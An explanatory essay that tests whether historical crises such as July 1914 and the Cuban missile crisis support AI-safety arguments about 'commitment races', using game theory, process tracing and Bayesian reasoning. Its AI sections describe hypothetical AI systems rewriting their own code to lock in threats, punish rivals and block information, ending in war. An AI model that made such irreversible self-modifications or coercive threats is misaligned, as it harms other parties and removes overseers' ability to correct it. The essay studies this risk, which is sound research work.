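# Drawing lessons about the dangers of commitment from a handful of historical crises

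## The claim about early commitments and the crises cited for it

A commitment is an act that makes it difficult or impossible to depart later from a stated course. People and governments often commit themselves to influence what others do. A government may publicly promise to defend an ally, for example, to deter attackers. The danger is that circumstances may change after it is too late to choose again. Political scientists and strategists often illustrate this danger with a few historical crises, above all the outbreak of the First World War in July 1914 and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. More recently, some researchers in AI safety have argued that advanced AI systems could bind themselves too early when bargaining with one another, with disastrous results. Whether the crises support that argument depends on how much anyone can infer from a handful of unusual events.

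### Commitment and the game of Chicken

Bargainers can sometimes gain by limiting their own options. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, illustrated this with the sale of a house. A buyer thinks the house is worth $20,000 but would like to pay $16,000. Simply announcing a limit of $16,000 will not persuade the seller, who suspects the buyer would pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who sees the bet can take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling pointed out that the tactic can fail, because the seller might pay the third party to release the buyer, or might already have made a similar bet at $19,000.

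Game theorists usually present the same idea with the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed toward each other, and each can swerve or drive straight. The payoffs in the table come from a Stanford University page on the game. The first number in each cell is driver A's payoff, the second is driver B's, and higher is better.

| | B swerves | B drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
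| **A drives straight** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver would most like to go straight while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst result for both. Each driver's best move is therefore the opposite of what the other does.

Suppose A throws the steering wheel out of the car while B is watching. A can now only go straight, so B must choose between swerving, for a payoff of 1, and crashing, for a payoff of 0. B swerves, and A gets 3. This works only if B sees this happen and still has time to turn. If both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

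Suppose the drivers cannot see each other's wheels, and a driver who keeps the wheel will swerve in the end. Let *q* be A's estimate of the probability that B has already thrown out the wheel. If A throws out the wheel, A gets 3 if B has kept the other one and 0 if B has not, which averages 3(1 − *q*). If A keeps it, A gets 2 if B has also kept the wheel and 1 if B has not, which averages 2 − *q*. Throwing it out is better whenever *q* is below one half. These are the same payoffs as in Chicken, so the chance to commit only moves the game one step earlier, to the choice of whether to throw out the wheel.

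The result depends heavily on how bad the crash is. With a crash payoff of −100 instead of 0, throwing out the wheel averages 3 − 103*q* and is the better choice only if *q* is below 1/102, or about 1%. A driver who understood the stakes and saw even a small chance that the other had already committed would keep the wheel. So the worry about early commitment is largely about parties who misjudge that chance or commit before thinking about it.

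Three terms describe how commitments can go wrong. *Lock-in* means that a commitment can no longer be undone when circumstances change. In a *commitment race*, each party gains by committing first, so all commit sooner than is wise. *Incompatible commitments* are those that two parties cannot both honour without conflict, as when both drivers in a game of chicken throw away their steering wheels.

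Schelling had already described how a race to commit can end in incompatible commitments. He imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. When people bargain face to face, the first to make a firm offer wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. When they bargain by letter, however, the oath binds the writer on signing, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. A buyer may sign for $16,000 while the seller's letter, signed for $19,000, is already in the post. No sale follows, even if both would have preferred a price in between. Schelling added that someone known to be unable to receive messages may have an advantage, since news of the other side's commitment cannot deter that person from making one. Each party therefore has some reason to be out of reach, and if both act on it, incompatible commitments become more likely.

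### The claim about AI systems

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, applied this reasoning to artificial agents. His argument concerns "consequentialists", by which he means agents that choose their actions entirely by the expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten a victim who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. It will also give in to credible threats from others, unless it has enough of a reputation to protect. Kokotajlo calls such agents both bullies and cowards. Whoever commits first can largely control what the others do, so each agent has a motive to commit as soon as possible. Each also has a motive to wait and learn more, but Kokotajlo expects the first motive to make the agent decide earlier, when it knows less than it should. If two agents commit in ignorance of each other, they may lock in an outcome that is terrible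 for both.

"First" here refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, which need not match the order in which they commit. A capable agent may learn a lot about another just by working out what it is likely to do. An agent gives way to the commitments it knows about when it chooses.

Kokotajlo's main example involves two artificial general intelligences, meaning AI systems with abilities as broad as a human's. Each thinks briefly about game theory and then alters itself so that it will resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. But they define bullying differently. One objects to any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into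 war.

Two reasonable standards can lead to incompatible demands. Suppose A and B must divide a resource, and A could use all of it but B could use only half. The Nash solution gives them half each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A two thirds and B one third, because A could use twice as much as B. If A follows the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B follows the Nash solution, A demands two thirds and B demands half. Together they demand seven sixths of the resource, and each regards the other as a bully.

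Kokotajlo suggests that AI systems might be more prone to this than people because an AI could make a drastic and lasting commitment just by changing its code, whereas people find it hard to bind themselves for life. An AI might also find it easier to convince others that the commitment is real. Some AI systems may be hard to retaliate against, and concern for reputation may restrain them less. Kokotajlo presents this as a risk that deserves more thought and does not predict that it will happen by default. At the end of the post, Kokotajlo admits to doubting whether the problem is a big one.

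The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, put forward a simpler version in April 2026, in Anthony DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. In it, two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource, and some time passes before either can verify what the other has done. Suppose the delay is one hour and the first AI binds its successor at noon. If the second AI does the same at half past twelve, it acts without knowing about the first. By the time both find out, their successors are committed to demands that total 120% of the resource. The delay in verification plays the same role as the post in Schelling's example of bargaining by letter.

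An obvious remedy is to make the commitment revocable, so that an AI demands 60% but backs down if it finds that the other AI has made an incompatible demand. DiGiovanni doubts that this would always help, because an AI may prefer to stay rigid if being known to back down would invite others to make high demands. The agenda then proposes research on ways of bargaining that would leave every party better off, whatever strategies they started with.

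Two months later, DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* set out a more general picture, in which AIs are not limited to rigid demands and can make commitments that depend on each other's. One AI might demand everything if it can prove that the other would eventually accept, and otherwise insist on at least half. The AIs can also commit to part of a strategy and leave the rest until they know more. Even so, they may end up with incompatible demands, such as 50% and 70%. DiGiovanni adds that an AI might shut off information about the other's commitments to show that early commitments will not influence it. If the other AI does the same, the two are back in the position of Schelling's unreachable negotiators.

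Some people have tried to show that a sufficiently intelligent system could easily solve the problem. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online post from April 2025, originally relied on the idea that an agent can escape pressure by refusing to simulate the other agent until it has made its own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and then claimed only that the proposed solution might stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating to disaster.

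Kokotajlo and DiGiovanni argue from theory, and neither names any of the crises described below. History becomes relevant when someone doubts that real parties behave as the theory predicts. Kokotajlo considers one such objection, that threats and costly fights are rather rare among people today, so there is little reason to expect them among AIs. He replies in part that they do happen among people, especially under anarchy, where no higher authority can restrain the parties. Relations between states are the standard example of anarchy, so international crises look like a good place to check the theory.

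### Five crises and their usual lessons

Writers on the dangers of commitment and of nuclear war return again and again to the same few episodes.

| Case | What happened | Usual lesson |
|---|---|---|
| July 1914 | After the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, Austria-Hungary sent Serbia a harsh ultimatum. The great powers mobilized their armies and were at war by early August. | Mobilization that is hard to reverse can turn a regional dispute into a general war. |
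| SIOP-62, 1961 | American planners drew up a single plan for an initial nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies. No president ever ordered the attack. | A plan fixed in advance can leave leaders with few choices in a crisis. |
| October 1962 | The United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, imposed a naval blockade and demanded their removal. The Soviet Union withdrew them after thirteen days of crisis and an exchange of concessions. | Public demands and mounting military risk can bring two sides close to a war that neither wants. |
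| September 1983 | The Soviet early-warning system falsely indicated that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm. | A technical fault could start a nuclear war. |
| Able Archer, November 1983 | NATO rehearsed its procedures for using nuclear weapons, and some Soviet forces went on higher alert. | One side may mistake an exercise for preparations to attack. |

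July 1914 comes closest to fitting the claim about early commitment. The historian Francis Gavin sets out the traditional account in *Crisis Instability and Preemption*. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together and planned to defeat France before Russia was ready, so it could not risk mobilizing late. The other powers knew this and had their own reasons to move first. Mobilization meant sending hundreds of thousands of men by rail on tight schedules that were hard to change once the trains were running. The plans also seemed to interlock, because one country's mobilization forced others to mobilize or risk defeat. In a passage of *Arms and Influence* reprinted by the blog Isegoria (2026), Schelling similarly describes a machinery of mobilization that was hard and dangerous to stop once in motion. Gavin notes that historians now dispute much of the traditional account.

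Even on the traditional account, 1914 illustrates lock-in and a race to move first more clearly than it illustrates commitment as a bargaining tactic. A driver in a game of chicken throws out the steering wheel so that the other driver will see it and give way. The general staffs wrote their railway schedules mainly to win a war, and the loss of flexibility was a side effect.

SIOP-62, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, also concerns lock-in. In *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan provided for the "optimum employment" of American nuclear forces in an initial attack. Some officials wanted an alternative. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a memorandum to Kennedy's military adviser Maxwell Taylor, summarizes a proposal by the White House aide Carl Kaysen for a much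 smaller surprise attack on the Soviet forces that could reach the United States. Taylor then asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs a series of questions. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, they reflected the concerns of Kennedy and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. This is evidence that leaders can inherit a plan they do not like, but not that such a plan leads to catastrophe, since nobody carried it out.

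The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is harder to classify. Game theorists often describe it as Chicken, but Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023), in *We haven't got but one more day*, argue that a simple threat does not explain it. They treat it as brinkmanship, which means deliberately creating a risk of disaster that one does not fully control. Their game has thirteen steps, one for each day of the crisis, and either side can concede at each step. If neither does, a catastrophe happens with some probability, which rises from day to day. A player can stop the risk only by conceding. Even if both leaders remain free to back down throughout, a catastrophe can still happen, because accidents and subordinates can cause it as well as the leaders' own decisions.

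The leaders in 1962 also kept more freedom than their public statements suggested. Khrushchev said that Soviet ships would ignore the blockade, yet the Soviet leadership ordered the ships carrying the most sensitive weapons to stop or turn around. If his statement was a commitment, he abandoned it within days. Kennedy demanded on television that the missiles be removed, but set no firm deadline. Schelling had warned in 1956 that it is seldom clear, even to the parties themselves, how strong a commitment is.

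The two episodes of 1983 involved false warning. Neither began with one side binding itself in order to make the other yield, so they bear on commitment only indirectly. If the Soviet leadership had bound itself to launch its missiles at any sign of attack, Petrov's doubts would have made no difference. American planning raised similar fears. The National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* describes the Pentagon's wish to be able to strike first if intelligence showed a Soviet attack was coming, and the risk that a mistaken warning would then start a war by accident.

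The five cases therefore support different claims. One is that racing to commit makes war more likely, another is that rigid plans deprive leaders of options, and a third is that accidents and false alarms can start a war nobody chose. All three may be true, but a false alarm in a Soviet bunker is not evidence for the first. Also, only one of the five cases ended in war.

Anyone who wants to get from these cases to a conclusion about AI systems has to take several steps, in roughly this order:

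1. State the lesson exactly enough that a case could count against it, and work out how much a few cases can establish.
2. Test whether the commitment caused the outcome, by asking what would probably have happened without it.
3. Allow for the crises that never happened, including those that a commitment may have prevented.
4. Judge how close the near misses really came to disaster.
5. Estimate how often a war of a kind that has never happened should be expected.
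6. Look for evidence beyond the famous crises, where there are more cases to compare.
7. Decide how much the result should count in the argument for work on how AI systems commit and bargain.

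## What a few cases can and cannot establish

The statement that early commitments lead to war can mean at least four things: that a commitment can cause a war, that commitments often do, that committing makes war more likely than holding back would, or that commitments will have the same effect in some new setting. Each of these needs its own kind of evidence.

### Four claims and what each one needs

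A single sound case is enough to show that a commitment *can* cause a war. Aviation safety offers a parallel. American pilots can report dangerous incidents confidentially to a national system. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes how the system's analysts noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the wake of a Boeing 757, even though they were following at the prescribed distance. A few such reports show that the prescribed distance is not always safe, but not how often it fails, because pilots choose whether to report. Tamuz warns that changes in the number of reports do not reliably track changes in safety.

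For the case to be sound, though, the commitment must have caused the war and not merely come before it. Tamuz points out that after a single accident it can be hard to tell whether an earlier condition contributed to it or was a coincidence. The argument therefore depends heavily on how historians explain July 1914, the only one of the five crises that ended in war.

To show that commitments *often* lead to war, one needs a base rate, meaning how often war occurs among all comparable situations, including those nobody remembers. If governments made ten commitments like those of July 1914 over a century and one led to a general war, the rate is 10%. If they made two hundred and one led to a general war, it is 0.5%. A history of that war would be the same in both cases. Van Evera (1997), in *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science*, distinguishes the strength of a cause from how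 common it is. Great white shark attacks are often lethal but explain few deaths because they are rare, while sunburn is less lethal but explains more deaths, through skin cancer. Railway timetables that force governments into war may likewise be very dangerous but rare.

Testing whether commitments raise the risk of war requires a comparison with what happens when governments do not commit. If one in ten public pledges to defend an ally ended in war, but one in five similar disputes without a pledge did, the pledges would be halving the risk. Conversely, a commitment that leads to war only one time in a hundred is dangerous if the risk would otherwise have been one in a thousand. The comparison works only if the disputes are alike in other respects, which is hard to ensure because governments tend to make pledges where they already expect trouble.

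Applying the lesson to a new setting requires a reason to think the same mechanism will operate there. Van Evera calls the circumstances a cause needs to have its effect "antecedent conditions". For example, sunshine makes grass grow only if some rain also falls. In Schelling's example of bargaining by letter, the antecedent condition is the postal delay. With a telephone, the buyer and seller would no longer sign incompatible offers by accident. Likewise, a well-supported lesson about armies and railways would carry over to AI systems only if those systems share whatever made the railways dangerous.

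### How one case can be informative

One case can still teach a good deal, because a well-documented crisis contains many separate facts. Political scientists call the systematic use of such facts *process tracing*. The analyst breaks an explanation into steps and looks for the traces that each step should have left in telegrams, minutes, diaries and orders. An explanation of a war by commitment might run like this:

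1. A government binds itself to a course of action.
2. Its commitment turns out to conflict with one that another government has made.
3. Leaders who now want to turn back find that they cannot.
4. War follows.

Van Evera counts six testable hypotheses in a chain with three links, one for each link and three for the connections that skip one or more steps, such as the one from the commitment straight to the war. The documents might confirm the beginning and the end but contain no evidence for step 3. In that case, the leaders did commit themselves and go to war, but perhaps because they had wanted the war all along.

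Van Evera considers case studies the best way to test most theories of war. Historians know the two world wars in great depth, but the record is much poorer beyond the fifteen or twenty best-documented wars. A large statistical sample would therefore consist mostly of wars that historians know much less about.

How much a piece of evidence proves depends on how strongly the explanation predicts it and whether other explanations also predict it. Van Evera distinguishes four kinds of test on this basis.

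A *hoop test* checks for something that must be true if an explanation is right. For example, a murderer must have been in the state on the day of the murder, so a suspect who was elsewhere is innocent. Being in the state is weak evidence of guilt, because many other people were there too. Lock-in can explain July 1914 only if mobilization was hard to halt. If documents showed that Germany could have stopped its trains without much difficulty, the explanation would fail. If they showed that it could not, the explanation would remain possible, but so would the rival view that Germany's leaders did not want to stop.

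A *smoking-gun test* looks for evidence that would be very surprising if the explanation were false. Someone seen holding a smoking gun moments after a shot very probably fired it, but most murderers are never seen like that, so not being seen with one doesn't clear a suspect. For lock-in, such evidence might be a diary entry in which a minister writes that he would call off the war if the troops were not already moving.

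A *doubly decisive* test settles the question either way, as when a security camera films the faces of bank robbers. Most historical evidence is much less conclusive, and Van Evera calls the weak kind a *straw in the wind*.

Historians often disagree about whether a piece of evidence favors one explanation over another. In the 1960s, researchers uncovered a meeting of 8 December 1912 between Kaiser Wilhelm II and his military leaders. The Fischer school, a group of historians who blame the German elite for planning a major war, regards this "war council" as evidence of that plan. If they are right, lock-in explains much less about 1914. Some critics reply that the Kaiser often vented his anger by saying things he did not mean, so the dispute is about whether his temper explains the record equally well.

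Missing evidence causes the opposite kind of dispute. Some historians think American leaders conspired to start the Spanish-American War of 1898 in order to seize the Philippines. Others object that there is no mention of a conspiracy in any diary, letter or official archive. The first group answers that good conspirators leave no records. Anyone who claims that leaders secretly felt trapped by their commitments can use the same defence, but this makes the claim harder to test.

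The choice of case also affects how strong the evidence is. Success in a *least-likely case*, where conditions are against a theory, supports the theory more than success in a case that seems to favour it. July 1914, with its railway timetables and interlocking war plans, is close to the most favourable case for a theory of lock-in. A harder test would be a crisis in which leaders had time, talked to each other and could easily reverse their orders, yet still became trapped. Failure there would count only mildly against the theory, because the conditions it needs might have been absent.

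The Cuban missile crisis is somewhat harder for the theory to explain, because both leaders kept some freedom to back down. Glaeser (2025) treats it as a "diagnostic event" and asks why the two governments came to the brink of nuclear war over relatively minor gains. Glaeser attributes this partly to the command and control problems that quickly arose for both leaders when military units moved from peacetime routines to field deployment. Studying one crisis closely can reveal a mechanism like this, but not how often it operates.

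Organizations face the same shortage of cases when they try to learn from rare events such as accidents. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines their strategies, which include experiencing the event more richly and simulating experience, for example by working through events that could have happened but did not. For aviation, the Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) similarly recommends treating a unique event as a detailed story and combining the interpretations of people with different expertise and backgrounds.

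Having several specialists interpret a crisis can greatly improve our understanding of it, but it does not add cases. Ten specialists may draw ten lessons from October 1962, but it remains one crisis with one outcome. March and colleagues note that an organization needs its members to agree on an interpretation as well as to get the history right. These needs can conflict. The story that mobilization trains could not be stopped in 1914 is easy to remember and teach, and it can remain the agreed version long after historians have begun to doubt it.

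### Adding up the cases

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes it possible to ask how much several cases prove together. It is simplest when stated in odds:

**odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if a hypothesis is true than if its rival is. In *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) think that it makes Van Evera's four categories unnecessary, since evidence can have any strength and is not simply a pass or a fail. The table shows the categories as ratios. The figures for the smoking gun come from an illustration they discuss, and the others are invented for comparison.

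| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if it is false | Odds multiplied by, if found | Odds multiplied by, if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking gun | 20% | 5% | 4 | 0.84 |
| Hoop | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 0.25 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 5% | 19 | 0.05 |
| Straw in the wind | 55% | 45% | 1.22 | 0.82 |

Fairfield and Charman comment that a ratio of 4 is noticeable but too weak to deserve the name of smoking gun.

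Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 4 (a probability of 20%) that early commitments greatly raise the risk of war, rather than making little difference. Suppose war would follow a commitment 60% of the time if this hypothesis is true and 30% of the time if the rival is true. Each commitment followed by war is then twice as probable under the hypothesis as under the rival, a likelihood ratio of 2.

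Five independent cases of this kind each double the odds, so together they multiply the odds by 32, from 1:4 to 8:1. But if anyone who knew the first case could have predicted the other four, those four add no evidence, and the odds rise only to 1:2.

| How the five cases are related | Combined likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 32 | 8 to 1 | 89% |
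| Partly dependent: 2 for the first case, 1.2 for each later one | about 4.1 | about even | 51% |
| The last four only repeat the first | 2 | 1 to 2 | 33% |

The difference comes from a basic rule of probability, which Fairfield and Charman say requires careful thought in historical work. Analysts have to judge each new piece of evidence in light of the evidence they have already used. For the second case, they have to ask how probable it is given both the hypothesis and the first case. If the first case makes the second certain whichever hypothesis is true, the second has a likelihood ratio of 1.

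The calculation also assumes that all five cases favour the same hypothesis, but the real cases are mixed. On the figures above, peace follows a commitment 40% of the time if the hypothesis is true and 70% of the time if the rival is. A peaceful outcome therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4/7 and counts against the hypothesis. If July 1914 counts as a war after a commitment and October 1962 as peace after one, their combined ratio is 2 × 4/7, or about 1.14, which barely moves the odds, from 1:4 to 1:3.5. Those who cite the Cuban crisis in support of the hypothesis must be relying on something other than its outcome, usually a judgement that war came very close. Even July 1914 is weaker evidence if writers picked it because it ended in war.

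A likelihood ratio also depends on the rival hypothesis. Fairfield and Charman imagine a murder in which the police find suspect A's glove at the scene. If the only other suspect is a stranger, the glove is strong evidence against A. It is much weaker if the other suspect is A's bitter former spouse, who could have taken the glove and planted it. Similarly, a rush to mobilize in 1914 looks like good evidence for lock-in if the alternative is that Europe's leaders were free to stop but blundered. It is weaker evidence if the alternative is that Germany wanted a war and meant to win it, because we would then expect a rush to mobilize anyway.

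None of these numbers comes from measurement, and researchers disagree about whether to use them at all. Fairfield and Charman caution that assigning probabilities to qualitative evidence involves a good deal of arbitrariness, but they still find it useful because it can show exactly where two scholars disagree. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, welcomed their later book as the first comprehensive approach to the method and recommended it even to those who prefer to reason informally. For the famous crises, the more useful lesson may be the informal one that the number of cases matters less than how much each adds to the others.

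### How independent the five cases are

The five cases overlap enough that they could reasonably be treated as two or three. Four of them concern the United States, the Soviet Union and their allies within a period of 22 years. SIOP-62 and the Cuban crisis involved the same president and the same defense secretary. The two alarms of 1983 came within two months of each other, under the same Soviet leadership and at a time of high tension. If that leadership was unusually afraid of a surprise attack, that fear helps explain both.

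July 1914 is not entirely separate from the Cuban missile crisis, although it happened half a century earlier and mostly involved other governments. President Kennedy had read *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's 1962 popular history of the start of the First World War. His brother Robert later recalled that the president was determined not to give anyone reason to write a similar book about the missile crisis.

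The two cases are connected because Kennedy had read a book about 1914. It may have made him more cautious, in which case the peaceful outcome in 1962 was partly a result of the war in 1914. The crisis would then be weaker evidence of how leaders fare when they have no such warning in mind. The book may also have affected how people described the crisis. Officials thinking about 1914 would be quick to notice, and later to record, any sign that events were slipping out of control.

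Fairfield and Charman give a similar example. A researcher hears a story from an informant in December, then finds it in a newspaper from the previous May. The informant cannot have influenced the newspaper but may well have read it, so the two sources support each other much less than they seem to. In the same way, part of the resemblance between accounts of October 1962 and accounts of July 1914 may come from Tuchman's account of 1914. Given the doubts about the traditional account of 1914, Kennedy may even have learned useful caution from a story that was partly wrong.

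### Whether the cases belong together

Adding up cases makes sense only if they are cases of the same thing. Scholars usually define a crisis as a change in hostile behaviour between states that makes fighting more likely. SIOP-62 was a plan, so it does not fit this definition. Petrov's false alarm does not fit well either, since the United States had done nothing to set it off.

Even crises that are clearly nuclear differ in ways that affect how they escalate. One classification sorts them into four types, based on whether either side has much to gain by using nuclear weapons first and how far leaders can control what happens. Control depends on factors such as firm command over the weapons, clear limits that both sides understand, and reliable ways to communicate.

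| | Leaders largely control escalation | Leaders have limited control |
|---|---|---|
| **Little to gain from striking first** | *Stability–instability*: nuclear war is unlikely, so the sides feel freer to clash at lower levels. Example: the border standoff between India and China at Doklam, 2017 | *Brinkmanship*: the main danger is that events run out of control. Example: Cuba, 1962 |
| **Much to gain from striking first** | *Staircase*: leaders may climb to nuclear use by deliberate steps. Example: the Kargil War between India and Pakistan, 1999 | *Firestorm*: war could come suddenly, by choice or by loss of control. Example: a possible future crisis between the United States and North Korea |

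July 1914 came before nuclear weapons, but the two questions still apply. On the traditional account, the powers felt strong pressure to move first and their leaders had limited control, which would put the crisis nearest to the firestorm type. The Cuban crisis is classed as brinkmanship, though this involves some judgement. The classification assumes that leaders saw little advantage in striking first, but the United States had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union in 1962, which could have been a reason to do so.

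The type of crisis matters because a commitment may be dangerous in one type and helpful in another. At Kargil, Pakistani troops had crossed the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. Because Pakistan threatened to use nuclear weapons first, it was fairly clear that a large Indian advance across the line would be very dangerous. India kept its forces on its own side, although it suffered heavier casualties as a result. A threat that both sides understood probably helped keep the war small. In a brinkmanship crisis, by contrast, a rigid threat could deprive leaders of the flexibility they need when something goes wrong.

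Pooling crises that were under firm control with crises that were not can hide the effects of commitment. Suppose that a commitment lowers the risk of war from 10% to 5% in firmly controlled crises and raises it from 10% to 30% in poorly controlled ones, and that 80 of 100 crises are firmly controlled. If nobody commits, 10 crises lead to war. If somebody commits in every crisis, war follows in 4 of the 80 firmly controlled crises and 6 of the 20 poorly controlled ones, so the total is still 10. The pooled figures suggest that commitment has no effect, even though it halves the risk in one group and triples it in the other.

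Studies of how nuclear weapons affect the outcomes of crises have variously found no effect, a limited effect and a substantial one. The mix of crises studied may explain this disagreement. Stability–instability crises are probably the most common type, since they are the safest to enter, so they may dominate a large sample. The famous cases overrepresent the most frightening crises, because those are the ones people remember.

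### How earlier beliefs shape the lesson

People seldom come to these cases without a view, and leaders are no different. Ernest May's *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973) argues that American policymakers often drew on history and usually did it badly, tending to seize on the first parallel that came to mind. Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) examines the American decisions of 1965 to fight in Vietnam, when officials compared the situation with Korea, the appeasement of Hitler at Munich and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu. It concludes that these comparisons helped shape the officials' choices and did not just justify them afterwards.

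The Cuban crisis has been interpreted in opposite ways. Advocates of nuclear superiority cite it, along with three other crises, as proof that having more nuclear weapons gives a state leverage. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) reexamines the same four cases and concludes that the leaders responsible for nuclear decisions did not experience superiority as leverage.

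Another common lesson is that nuclear crises frighten leaders into arms control. Bidgood (2025), in *Five Questions on What History Can Teach Us About Today's Nuclear World*, describes archival research that tests this idea against what leaders did after several crises. Arms control followed only some of them, including the Cuban crisis, and Bidgood attributes it mainly to what the leaders already believed. Kennedy had strongly supported arms control long before October 1962, and the crisis gave him a chance to act on that belief. A president who thought a stronger deterrent was the best protection might respond to the same kind of crisis by building more weapons.

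Bayes' rule lets earlier beliefs affect a conclusion through the starting odds. If those beliefs also determine how one reads the evidence, they are counted twice. Suppose two analysts start with odds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 4 that commitments are dangerous. Influenced by those beliefs, the first judges the Cuban crisis to be twice as probable if commitments are dangerous as if they are not, and the second judges it to be half as probable. Their odds become 8 to 1 and 1 to 8. Studying the same crisis has moved them further apart, and each can now cite it as support.

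One safeguard is to decide what each explanation predicts before looking at the documents. Fairfield and Charman also suggest that researchers report likelihood ratios and let readers supply their own starting odds, or repeat the calculation from several starting points. If the five crises had a combined ratio of 32, someone who began at 1 to 4 would reach 8 to 1, and a sceptic who began at 1 to 99 would reach about 1 to 3. With a combined ratio of 2, which is more accurate if the cases largely repeat one another, the sceptic would reach only about 1 to 50 and have little reason to change policy.

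## Testing whether a commitment caused a war: July 1914

The claim that commitments caused the First World War depends on a *counterfactual*, a claim about what would have happened had some past fact been different. Counterfactuals are hard to check because nobody can rerun July 1914 without the war plans. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, writes that countless scholars have studied millions of pages of documents and still do not agree on what caused the war.

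The argument concerns a few days at the end of the crisis.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary sends Serbia an ultimatum. |
| 24–25 July | Russia decides to stand by Serbia and secretly begins to prepare for mobilization. |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia. |
| 29 July | Russia orders a partial mobilization, against Austria-Hungary only. |
| 30 July | Before dawn, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, urges Vienna to negotiate. In the evening Russia orders general mobilization, which includes its armies facing Germany. |
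| 31 July | Germany demands that Russia stop. |
| 1 August | Germany mobilizes and declares war on Russia. France mobilizes. |
| 3–4 August | Germany declares war on France and invades Belgium. Britain declares war on Germany. |

### How to test a counterfactual

Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, argues that we can test whether something was a cause only by looking for similar real cases in which it was absent or by imagining the same case without it. Anyone who explains a single war therefore relies on a counterfactual, even if they don't state it.

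Fearon also puts the point in statistical terms. The *degrees of freedom* in a study are the number of cases, minus the number of proposed causes, minus one. If the result is negative, the cases alone cannot support any causal claim. With one war and one proposed cause, the result is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Fearon lists 22 causes that scholars have proposed for the First World War, from nationalism to leaders' personalities, which would make the result −22.

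Some counterfactuals need no defence. Nobody asks for a survey to show that a man with a bullet through his heart would have lived without it. Harder ones need general principles about how people behave, together with historical facts about the case. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin set out criteria for judging them in 1996, in *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*. Three matter most for 1914:

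- **Change as little as possible.** It is easier to imagine a minister making a different decision, especially one that he considered at the time, than to imagine Europe without nationalism.
- **Keep the change consistent with everything else.** If one fact had been different, others might have been different too, and some of those could have caused the war anyway. Fearon, following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, calls this requirement "cotenability".
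- **Trace each link.** The argument should explain how each step leads to the next, because a story with many uncertain steps is improbable even if every step is plausible.

Fearon adds that a critic has to show that the imagined change would have brought other changes that would have affected the outcome. Saying that the imagined change could never have happened is not a valid objection.

Something can pass such a test and still not be a cause in any useful sense. The philosopher Blaise Pascal suggested that history would have been different if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter. Perhaps the First World War would then never have happened, but it would be odd to list her nose among its causes. Fearon considers one answer, that a cause must make the outcome more likely than the many alternatives. The war plans of 1914 might meet that standard, but Cleopatra's nose does not, because it did not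 make a war in 1914 any more likely than countless other futures.

### The case that the plans trapped the leaders

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor called the events of 1914 a "war by timetable". Barbara Tuchman wrote that the heads of state tried to back away at the last moment but that military schedules dragged them forward. In 1984 the political scientists Jack Snyder and Stephen Van Evera offered a theory of why the schedules had so much power.

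Van Evera (1984) argues in *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War* that European leaders greatly overestimated the advantage of attacking. Machine guns, barbed wire and railways had strengthened the defender, but generals and politicians expected the side that struck first to win quickly. If an attack can decide a war in weeks, a lead of a few days matters a great deal. The French commander, Joseph Joffre, warned his government that each day's delay in calling up reservists would lose France ten to twelve miles of territory.

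Leaders also believed that they or their enemies could gain this lead in secret. The Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, hoped to begin general mobilization without announcing it, but the next morning the German ambassador astonished the foreign ministry by arriving with one of the red posters that called up the reservists. Van Evera counts five major early military moves and finds that governments tried to hide four of them. Their rivals usually noticed within a day and responded a day or two later, so he estimates that going first could gain a country at most about two to four days.

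Germany's plan left the least room for delay. The Schlieffen Plan sent the army through Belgium to defeat France before Russia was ready, so any Russian preparations used up time that Germany needed in the west. The plan also required German troops to take the Belgian city of Liège, a vital railway junction, before the Belgians could prepare its defence or destroy its bridges and tunnels. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the General Staff, considered its capture essential and wanted to attack as soon as war began. For Germany, mobilizing therefore meant attacking almost immediately, while other armies could in principle mobilize and wait behind their borders.

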